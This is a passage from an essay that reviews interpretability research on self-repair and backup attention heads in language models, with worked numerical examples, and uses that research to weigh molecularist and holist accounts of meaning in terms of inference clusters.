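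Groups of heads can also matter more than tests of individual heads suggest. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the damage from ablating five induction heads, the wider community of heads around them, and both together. The damage isn't additive, and the paper interprets this as a sign of redundancy that single-head tests miss. The paper identifies the community from the model's weights alone, so researchers might be able to include backup heads in a circuit without first ablating the main ones.

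*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair on ordinary text of the kind models learn from, so it isn't limited to prompts that researchers design for a particular task.

Some models do something similar without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means right angles. When the researchers changed how much one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction.

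In a model like this, ablating a layer should also weaken the next layer's opposition to it, which would reduce the apparent damage. But Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model family where researchers discovered backup heads, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't explain the backups in the name circuit. Different models may compensate for ablations in different ways.

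Redundancy also varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take in both images and text, when the image conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. Some attention heads favour the answer based on prior knowledge, and ablating them all together often changes the model's answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of these changes could not be produced by ablating any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

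Each of these 21 heads in Qwen-VL makes a small contribution in the intact model, and the others can maintain the answer without it even if their own outputs don't change. The heads therefore aren't backups in the sense that applies to the name circuit. If an ablation doesn't change the answer, other heads may have compensated, they may already have been contributing enough, or the ablated head may have been irrelevant. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to ablate heads in combination and measure how the outputs of the remaining heads change.

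## What produces self-repair

Language models don't lose attention heads in ordinary use, so training gives them no obvious reason to prepare for it, and the Hydra effect occurs even without dropout. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for other causes in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated one head at a time and defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

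$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. If a researcher replaces the head's output with the output it gives on unrelated text, its direct effect drops to about zero, a change of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, because later parts of the model contributed less to the logit without the head.

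Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair, but ablating them still lowered the logit somewhat on average.

Self-repair was also very noisy. When the same head was ablated, later components made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where the model did better without the head. For many heads, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the effect of ablating the head on that token. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and proposed several.

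### Rescaling

Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length, a rescaling step omitted from the formula for the residual stream. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing that output shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

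If nothing else in the model can react to the ablation, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it. Take a logit of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which counts as 0.29 of self-repair even though no head, neuron or layer has responded.

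Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in Pythia-160M because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer, so only the rescaling comes after the heads in the last layer. They chose one of these heads that shows the effect well. Its ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping to predict that token.

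Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this a rough indication, because the raw percentages were often so extreme that they had to cap each token's figure at 0 and 100%. Elsewhere the paper gives 30% as a share of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair made up for 60% of a head's direct effect in total, and rescaling made up for 30%, rescaling would account for half of the self-repair.

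Rescaling multiplies all the tokens' scores by nearly the same factor. It can therefore raise the probability of the top-ranked token, but it can't restore a correct answer that has dropped to second place or replace information that the head supplied.

### Erasure and copy suppression

In *erasure*, a later part of the model cancels some of what an earlier part has added. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. This happens only if the neuron depends on the head. If a third component drove them both, the neuron would still subtract 0.7 after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full 1.

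Rushing and Nanda looked for neurons that offset ablations in the last MLP layer of several models. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that did most to offset an ablation had usually been lowering the correct token's score before the ablation, and lowered it less afterwards. A few neurons often had a large effect. In Llama 7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the important neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

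Attention heads can do something similar. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", the model works as follows:

1. Earlier parts raise the score of "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love", because the residual stream already favours that word.
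3. The head lowers the score of "love", which helps "war".

McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9% of head 10.7's effect on the model's predictions to this process, which they call copy suppression. The head makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most heads make it more so. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether such heads form to reduce overconfidence, since they might instead form to hold back naive copying by earlier heads.

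In the name task, ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how the ablation changed the direct effects of the later heads and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Unlike the negative heads, which attend to "Mary" more when the name movers copy it, the backup heads attend to it less. After the ablation, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that raises the score of "Mary" hardly changed what most backup heads did, so some other information in that output seems to control them.

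### How the mechanisms add up

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the repair in the name task into three parts: weaker copy suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and rescaling. When they zero-ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits and the other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling.

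The amount of repair depends heavily on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. One reason is that Pythia-410M normally suppresses the right name by 1.1 logits and Pythia-12B by only 0.2, so the larger model has much less suppression to release.

Backup heads still matter in the large model. In a separate test on Pythia-12B, holding the responding heads at their normal outputs increased the loss by about 0.30 logits, although the net change across the remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that cancel each other, but they haven't tested this.

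### Jobs left undone

Rescaling and weaker suppression don't explain why a backup head starts copying a name. Rushing and Nanda explain this with the *iterative inference* hypothesis, which says that each layer tends to improve a draft of the final prediction held in the residual stream. For example, an early part of the model might add a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so and add a signal that the copying is done. If a researcher ablated that head, the second signal would be missing, and a later head would copy the name.

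Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into its own input, the head's direct effect fell, and it fell further the more they added. This would be expected if the output includes a "done" signal, although the direct effect of other heads increased. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, so they can copy names without any ablation. They began copying in the name task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive.

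Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that later parts don't compensate for induction heads or previous token heads. Some jobs, such as that of the S-inhibition heads, also need several specialised heads in a fixed order, and a model is unlikely to contain many copies of such a sequence. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for simple jobs that many heads can do.

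### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues think self-repair has a single explanation: the later parts that seem to compensate for an ablated earlier part already react to its signal in the intact model, and ablation only changes the strength of that signal. To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it.

Four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the model's total preference for the right answer.

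The dose describes where an intervention puts a core neuron between its two natural activations. If a researcher sets the neuron to the value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the present one.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, $\Delta$ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1, setting it to 4 gives 0, and setting it to 2 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, which pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than a real false statement would. On the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which helps the model reach the right answer.

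Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But if a neuron's two activations are close together, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint produces a large dose. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues found had a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the other text is true or false.

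### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later parts of the four models responded. Each part was a single neuron or a similarly small piece of a head or MLP layer. They had selected these parts from the models' weights, before any intervention, because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. At each dose, they gave the part the activation it would have on the opposite statement and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. This drop is the part's contribution, which is negative if the part works against the right answer.

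Within the range of natural activations, from 1 to −1, the contribution $E$ followed a roughly straight line:

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core favours neither answer, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the part responds to the core. A part with a negative $\gamma$ is a *counterweight*, because it contributes less the more strongly the core favours the right answer. A part with a positive $\gamma$ is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on. The counterweight in this table has values close to those of a neuron in Mistral 7B, and the relay is invented:

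| Dose of the core | Counterweight (own −0.4, γ −0.4) | Relay (own 0.1, γ 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | −0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.125 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.05 |

An ablation that moved the core from 1 to 0 would raise the counterweight's contribution by 0.4. A researcher might report this as compensation, although the neuron works against the right answer both before and after the ablation.

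Of the 81 parts, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. These proportions may not hold for other parts, because the researchers selected parts related to truth and falsity. They fitted a line to each part's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1. In the median case, the line predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 to within 9% of the part's range. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted these contributions better, so the response is slightly curved, and it levels off beyond −1.

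The model's weights also partly predict the response before any intervention. The more closely a part's input weights matched the core's output, the larger $\gamma$ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the idea that the connection already exists in the intact model, although the match doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 responded by far the most strongly. The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, was curved, but it became straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7. The count of seven depends on how the comparison values are chosen. Under another method, all ten heads responded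 reliably.

The law might also explain why self-repair is so noisy. If a counterweight has a $\gamma$ of −0.4 and resample ablation gives doses between 1 and −1, the apparent compensation will vary between 0 and 0.8. But Ahmad and colleagues' main results come from one task at one answer position, and they leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

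Gong and colleagues treat some backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues say that compensating heads are active all along. These descriptions are more compatible than they sound. A head with an own contribution of 0.2 and a $\gamma$ of −0.2 contributes 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 in the intact model, 0.1 at a dose of 0.5, and 0.2 at a dose of 0. It looks dormant in the intact model but follows the law exactly. It counts as a counterweight, although it doesn't oppose the right answer at any of these doses.

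The law excludes a threshold, where a head doesn't respond to small changes in the core and switches on only after a large one. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their results don't rule it out elsewhere. There is little sign of it in GPT-2 small, since most responses were gradual in both teams' experiments.

Gong and colleagues set the output of all three name movers to zero, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed which name two of them promoted. Even at a dose of −1, those two heads still copied a name, though the wrong one. If backups respond to a signal that the copying hasn't been done, as the iterative inference hypothesis suggests, zero ablation should trigger them more strongly than a change of name. This could be why Ahmad and colleagues detected no response in head 10.6, Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

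### Two estimates for rescaling

Rushing and Nanda's estimate for rescaling was about 30%, while Ahmad and colleagues put it at 4.5% at most. Both figures can be right, because they measure different things after different interventions.

Ablation deletes an output, which tends to shorten the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the core's output with another of a similar kind, which needn't shorten the vector and can lengthen it at extreme doses. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletion, and they recommend controlling for rescaling in any deletion experiment.

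The 30% is also a share of a head's direct effect and includes the amplification of the whole logit, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution. If rescaling amplifies everything by 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, but a neuron that contributes −0.8 changes by only −0.016. Rescaling also can't reverse the sign of a contribution, but some of the neurons went from opposing the right answer to supporting it. In Gemma, one went from −1.42 to +1.22 on true statements at the most extreme dose.

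The 4.5% comes from three example neurons, each in a different model, at that same extreme dose. At a dose of −1, rescaling explained at most 0.6% of the change.

### Self-repair without ablation

Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and that some self-repair may be only a side effect of this. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the rescaling factor fixed, or using path patching. Repair through rescaling fits their description well because it depends on how an ablation changes the length of the residual stream.

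Compensation can also occur without deletion. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to a few crude values, so the heads still worked, but badly. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.54. They deliberately made the rounding poor, so the size of the effect isn't typical of the compression companies use to make models cheaper to run.

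The cancellation between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found happens without any intervention on the model. The correction grows roughly in proportion to what the previous layer adds. Models learn to do this during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, there was no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21%.

Much of self-repair comes from responses that are part of how these models normally work, even if their purpose isn't to repair damage. For example, a head that suppresses copied words will make an ablation look less harmful, even if this never benefits a model.

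In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the text given to models rather than the models' heads, which might seem a more natural test. They trained small models without MLP layers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. They also gave five language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences mixed in. The models often still answered correctly, even though the small ones had never seen a corrupted sequence in training.

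To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck restored clean activations one position at a time. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and near the last layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Ablating all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal when averaged over layers, but an individual layer could still matter.

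This is recovery without ablation, but it isn't evidence of self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense. Garg and Beck call the two problems related but distinct. A sequence like 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 shows its rule several times, so a model can lose one number and find the rule in the others without one part of the model taking over from another. To show self-repair, a researcher would have to find a head whose direct effect falls because of the corrupted text, and then check whether later parts contribute more as a result.

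## What redundancy implies for the boundary of a cluster

Self-repair gives a critic of the cluster reading another argument, which doesn't depend on circuits sharing parts:

1. When a researcher ablates a circuit, the model can still make the inference by another route.
2. An inference that survives the loss of a circuit does not consist in that circuit.
3. So the boundary of the circuit is not the boundary of the inference cluster.

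No one seems to have published this argument from replacement either. The evidence for its first premise covers only one stage of the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe. When they ablated the name movers at that stage, other heads took over the copying. That doesn't show that GPT-2 small has a second complete circuit, with its own way of detecting the repeated name.

The second premise is ambiguous, because "inference" can mean a single event or a kind of event. A letter can arrive by post even if the sender would have emailed it during a postal strike. Similarly, the name movers may copy "Mary" in one run even if other heads would have copied it without them. The premise is more plausible for kinds of inference, and clusters consist of kinds. A molecularist who puts the inference from "killed" to "dead" in the cluster for "kill" is talking about a kind of inference.

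### One inference, several mechanisms

A molecularist can accept the argument's conclusion and keep her theory of meaning. Philosophers of mind distinguish a *role* (a job) from its *realiser* (whatever does the job). The role of night watchman stays the same when someone else fills in for the usual watchman. An inference cluster is a set of inferences, so it is a kind of role, and attention heads are at most its realisers. If backup heads carry out the same inference as the name movers, the cluster hasn't changed.

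Block gives an example that shows why a theory of roles has to ignore some differences. Suppose your pains make you say "darn" and mine make me say "damn". A theory that defined pain by all its mentally significant causes and effects would imply that we never share a mental state. Molecularists reply that we can use a coarser description, and Block objects that nobody has said which causes and effects to leave out. A list of attention heads is finer still, since it separates two mechanisms even when every inference is the same. But here the molecularist can easily answer Block by leaving out any difference between mechanisms that doesn't affect the inferences.

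Her reply resembles the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's point that different determinants can produce the same meaning. In an example from its *Notes to Meaning Holism*, what someone means by "mug" is the set of objects that makes most of her beliefs about mugs true. If she used to believe that her favourite mug was in the kitchen and now believes it is in the study, one determinant of the meaning has changed, but the set of objects probably hasn't. The notes refer readers to Henry Jackman, who wrote the entry, and Peter Pagin for more on such views. They add that Eli Dresner's approach, which models meaning on measurement, also lets many patterns of use correspond to one meaning.

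In the mug example, *all* of the speaker's beliefs help to determine the set. That is a kind of holism, so a molecularist can borrow only the example's many-to-one structure. She also needs that structure at an earlier step. A model's components determine which inferences it makes, and those inferences determine what its words mean. The encyclopedia's point is that different inferences can give a word the same meaning. Redundancy is evidence that different sets of components can also produce the same inferences.

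Redundancy might help to explain why meanings are stable, because if a model has several routes to an inference, one of them can weaken without the inference disappearing. But the dispute about holism concerns a different threat to stability. Holists have to explain why learning about the elephants in the Seattle Zoo doesn't change what "elephant" means, and having spare attention heads doesn't explain this.

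### Sails and oars

The molecularist's reply works only if both routes carry the same inference, and producing the same word doesn't show that they do. Biologists distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. *Degeneracy*, which draws on a review by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, defines redundancy as the presence of identical components with identical functions. Degenerate components have functions that overlap only partially. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares redundancy to a boat with two engines, and degeneracy to a boat with sails and oars. According to *Networked buffering*, degenerate components respond alike only under some conditions, as when sails and oars can both move a boat in wind but only the oars can move it on a calm day.

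The backup heads in GPT-2 small are closer to degenerate parts, which differ but can do the same job, than to identical spares. Only four of the eight behave like name movers in the intact model, and two others copy both names. A head that copies "Mary" and "John" equally can't by itself carry an inference to Mary rather than John. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant modules, but they think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only part of the text a model learned from. Degeneracy would explain this, because parts that behave differently on other text may do the same thing on 15 sentence templates.

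A model could have two routes for the name task, one that discards any name that occurs twice and one that discards the giver. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both routes lead to "Mary". If we insert "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so the first route has no name left to choose. The second still leads to "Mary", and only the second uses an inference that could belong to the meaning of "give". A molecularist who treated the two routes as realisers of one role would be mistaken, but tests on the original templates would not show this. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to disable each route in turn and test the other on many kinds of sentence.

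On the cluster reading, we could find the edge of a cluster by measuring the edge of a circuit. The distinction between role and realiser undermines this method, because if several mechanisms can carry one inference, we need to know what counts as the same inference before we can decide which mechanisms belong together. A circuit is still evidence that a model makes an inference and of how it does so, but we can't use it to locate the edge of the cluster.

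### Two routes joined by OR

A defender of the cluster reading might try to recover the edge by finding *every* route to an inference and drawing the boundary around all of them. Wang and colleagues give a simple example of what this involves. A model has two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which run side by side and share no parts. An OR operation combines their results, so the model succeeds if either circuit does. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the possible results are:

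| What the researcher ablates | Full model | $C_1$ running alone | $C_1$ and $C_2$ running without the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $C_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $C_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$C_1$ matches the full model when nothing is ablated, but it doesn't fully explain the model, because in the second row the full model still succeeds without $C_1$. Only the last column matches the full model in every row.

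Removing parts one at a time misses a pair of redundant circuits, because removing either circuit changes nothing while the other remains. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend also running the model on an altered sentence with a different answer, then restoring the activations from the original sentence one part at a time. Restoring either circuit brings back the original answer, so this method finds both. But it misses parts that work only in combination (an AND connection), because restoring one has no effect without the other. Chen and colleagues therefore use both methods.

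A circuit found by removal alone can depend on chance, which makes its boundary a poor candidate for the boundary of a meaning. If a search program tries removing each part in turn and makes the removal permanent when it does no harm, it will discard whichever of the two routes it tries first and then have to keep the other. Chen and colleagues ran each search in GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds. On the name task, they used a popular search algorithm to find circuits of 1,000 connections. The circuits found by removal alone differed from one another by about 90 more connections, on average, than the circuits found by both methods.

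Another of their results is more encouraging for the molecularist. In the name circuit, OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads are interchangeable, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. But "function" here means a head's class in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and heads in the same class may still behave differently on other kinds of text.

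### Three tests of membership

Even when researchers have found both routes, they need a rule for deciding which parts belong to the mechanism of an inference. There are at least three plausible tests:

- **Activity:** the part contributes to the answer in the intact model.
- **Dependence:** ablating the part by itself changes the answer, or at least the model's preference for it.
- **Reserve:** the part would contribute if the other route failed.

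Suppose $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both always active. Each passes the activity and reserve tests but fails the dependence test, which therefore excludes both from the mechanism even though the model needs at least one of them to succeed. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that overdetermination makes interpretability researchers systematically miss causes.

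Now suppose $C_2$ stays idle unless $C_1$ fails. Then $C_2$ passes only the reserve test, and the results for $C_1$ are the same as before. This is *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another can. *Skill Path* (2024) points out that testing a single cause in a neural network can hide the effects of the others.

The heads in GPT-2 small are a less tidy example, but the three tests disagree there too. Gong and colleagues' measurements give the following effects on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

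| | Direct contribution in the intact model | Loss when ablated alone | Loss when ablated after the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.02 |

(The last column comes from subtraction. Ablating all eleven heads costs 1.30, and ablating only the backups costs 0.30, so ablating the name movers after the backups costs 1.00.)

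The name movers are more than four times as important as the backups by the activity test, but the two groups are almost equal by the other two tests. Each group matters little while the other is present and a good deal once the other is gone, so the last two columns alone don't show which group is the backup.

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the same difficulty in neuroscience. Neuroscientists used brain scans to look for regions sufficient for a task and studied brain damage to look for regions necessary for it, hoping that the two methods together would identify regions that were both. But different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, so they had to accept that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for it.

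### What a speaker would infer

Theories that explain meaning by inference usually include the inferences a speaker is *disposed* to make, even if she never makes them. Most people have never inferred that a cactus someone killed is dead, but they would if the question came up. The activity test is too narrow for such a theory because it covers only what happens in particular runs. The dependence test is also unsuitable because it can exclude both of the routes that give the model its disposition. This leaves the reserve test, which includes the backup heads in the cluster. GPT-2 small is reliably disposed to choose "Mary" partly because several groups of heads can copy the name.

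However, a disposition to infer concerns what a speaker would do if she heard different premises, whereas the reserve test concerns what she would do if part of her brain stopped working. A molecularist could therefore exclude the backups on the grounds that nothing in ordinary use switches off the name movers. The case for including them would be stronger if the backups did the copying on some ordinary text.

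If the reserve test is the right one, we may have to keep adding parts to the mechanism. GPT-2 small retains about half of its preference for "Mary" when all eleven heads are removed, so other parts must also support the answer, and those parts may have backups of their own.

Wang and colleagues used a similar test, which they call *minimality*, to check that their circuit contained nothing unnecessary. A head passes if it matters once some set of other heads in the circuit has been removed. Every head passed, though some had small effects, the smallest being about 1% of the original logit difference. The other heads had to come from within the circuit, which has 26. If they could come from anywhere in the model, there would be $2^{143}$ possible sets to remove for each head tested, and most heads would probably pass with at least one of them. The model's final rescaling step would also pass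 for every behaviour, because it amplifies whatever remains after an ablation, though nobody would want to include it in the meaning of a word.

Redundancy doesn't make the cluster larger. If eleven heads all carry the same inference, they add one inference to the cluster, just as three heads would. The extra heads are a problem only for someone who wants to use the boundary of the mechanism to determine the boundary of the cluster.

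The severity of the problem depends on the kind of compensation. The known backups in GPT-2 small respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, so a researcher has a reason to add these heads to the cluster and stop there. Diffuse compensation provides no such stopping point. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that no neuron in the Pythia-160M layer is in the top ten more than 16% of the time, so at least 63 neurons must appear there at some point (10 divided by 0.16 is 62.5). The true number could be much higher, since the layer has 3,072 neurons. If the boundary included all the neurons that ever appear in the top ten, most of them would be unimportant to the repair on any given prompt.

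The most reasonable policy is probably to include specific backups in the cluster and to treat diffuse compensation as part of the model's general machinery, like rescaling. But there may be no sharp line between the two, and the evidence for specific backups comes mainly from one small model.

Gong and colleagues conclude that the explanation of a self-repairing model has to describe how responsibility shifts when someone disrupts the circuit found in the intact model, so that circuit alone can't be the explanation. A molecularist could accept this and match each inference with a family of circuits, one for each kind of disruption, provided she has some other way to tell that all the circuits in the family carry the same inference.

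### When nothing takes over

The argument from replacement assumes that another route takes over after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues deny this, because they think an ablation mostly reduces opposition that was already there. Similarly, a car may hold its speed without a second engine starting if the driver eases off the accelerator and the brake together.

Where this account is correct, the first premise of the argument fails, because the model has no replacement route for the inference. The three tests also give different results. A counterweight is active in the intact model, but it works against the right answer, and ablating it alone strengthens the model's preference for that answer. The counterweight helps set the strength of the inference but isn't another way of making it. Researchers can also find counterweights in the intact model, so they don't need to decide which hypothetical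 failures count.

Released opposition is also limited by how much opposition the model had to begin with. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve the right name. Suppression of that name fell with these removals, and almost none was left by the tenth.

But release doesn't explain everything, because Gupta and colleagues also found backup heads that contributed more after the ablation. To see what these heads respond to, they removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads and left it in place everywhere else. The backup heads' contributions hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly, while the heads that suppress copied words opposed the answer less. So the backups don't simply react to the missing output of the heads they replace, and the signal that activates them probably arrives through other parts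 of the model. That signal could still travel along a connection that is active in the intact model, so the result doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, but it does show that backup heads and suppressing heads need separate explanations.

Ahmad and colleagues' experiments also show a more ordinary kind of redundancy. In three of their four models, a core of two neurons carried much of the verdict on whether a statement was true. When the researchers slightly weakened the signal in both neurons, later parts of the model responded by more than the sum of their responses to weakening each neuron alone. The researchers attribute the excess to the signal that one neuron still carries when they weaken only the other. A critic could therefore restate the argument from replacement without backups, using two parts that always carry the same signal. The molecularist would give the same reply, that one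 role can have two realisers.

### Clusters that change with the context

If no fixed boundary fits the evidence, a defender of the cluster reading can use Bilgrami's theory. Bilgrami distinguishes *aggregate* contents, which depend on everything a speaker believes, from *local* contents, which depend only on the beliefs that matter in a particular conversation. The circuit a researcher traces on one prompt would then identify a local cluster, even if another prompt gave a different circuit. Bilgrami also holds that local contents, unlike aggregate ones, have a kind of psychological reality, which should appeal to anyone who hopes to find them in a mechanism.

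A word then no longer has one cluster in every context, so the defender has given up an important part of molecularism. The encyclopedia also raises objections to Bilgrami's theory itself. Two people in the same conversation may treat different beliefs as relevant. Someone who passes on news believes something that the listener doesn't yet believe, so the two may start out meaning different things. Bilgrami can stipulate that local contents include only what both people accept, but people who disagree act on the beliefs this rule leaves out, so the contents are less useful for explaining what they do.

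The theory also makes some mistakes impossible. Suppose two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and they answer "sugar" when someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one type of plant. They are wrong, because sugar also comes from beet. But if their belief is part of what "sugar" means in that conversation, their answer has to be right.

A similar problem arises for circuits. GPT-2 small sometimes prefers "John" after an added sentence that repeats Mary's name. If the inferences active on a prompt determine what the words mean in that prompt, it is hard to explain why "John" is a mistake.

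Bilgrami's theory also fits self-repair poorly. His contexts differ in what is relevant to a conversation, but an ablation changes only the model. Suppose that after an ablation, a model uses different heads to make all the same inferences about sugar. If its local cluster were whatever circuit was active, an offer of sugar for the coffee would now mean something different to the model, even though its inferences from the offer were unchanged.

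## How much of a behaviour a circuit explains

A circuit leaves out most of the network, and the omitted parts usually make some difference to what the model does. A critic of the cluster reading can ask why those parts shouldn't count as well. The answer depends partly on how much of a behaviour the circuit accounts for, which is hard to measure.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their name circuit against three criteria. $M$ is the full model, and $F(M)$ is its average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, which is 3.56. $F(C)$ is the same average after mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit $C$, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without a set of parts $K$.

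A circuit is *faithful* if it performs about as well as the full model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the name circuit this is 0.46, which means that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit is *complete* if it also matches the model when both lose the same parts. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. (If $K$ is empty, this is just faithfulness.)

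A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing unnecessary. For every part $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other parts in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

Nobody can check completeness in full, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues removed random sets and whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, and found only small gaps between the two. They then searched for the largest gap by building up sets part by part, and found one of 3.09, which by coincidence is also 87% of the original logit difference. A gap that size would appear if, for instance, removing the same heads destroyed the circuit's preference for the right name but hardly affected the model's. The sets mixed heads from several classes and were hard to interpret, so they don't show what the circuit is missing.

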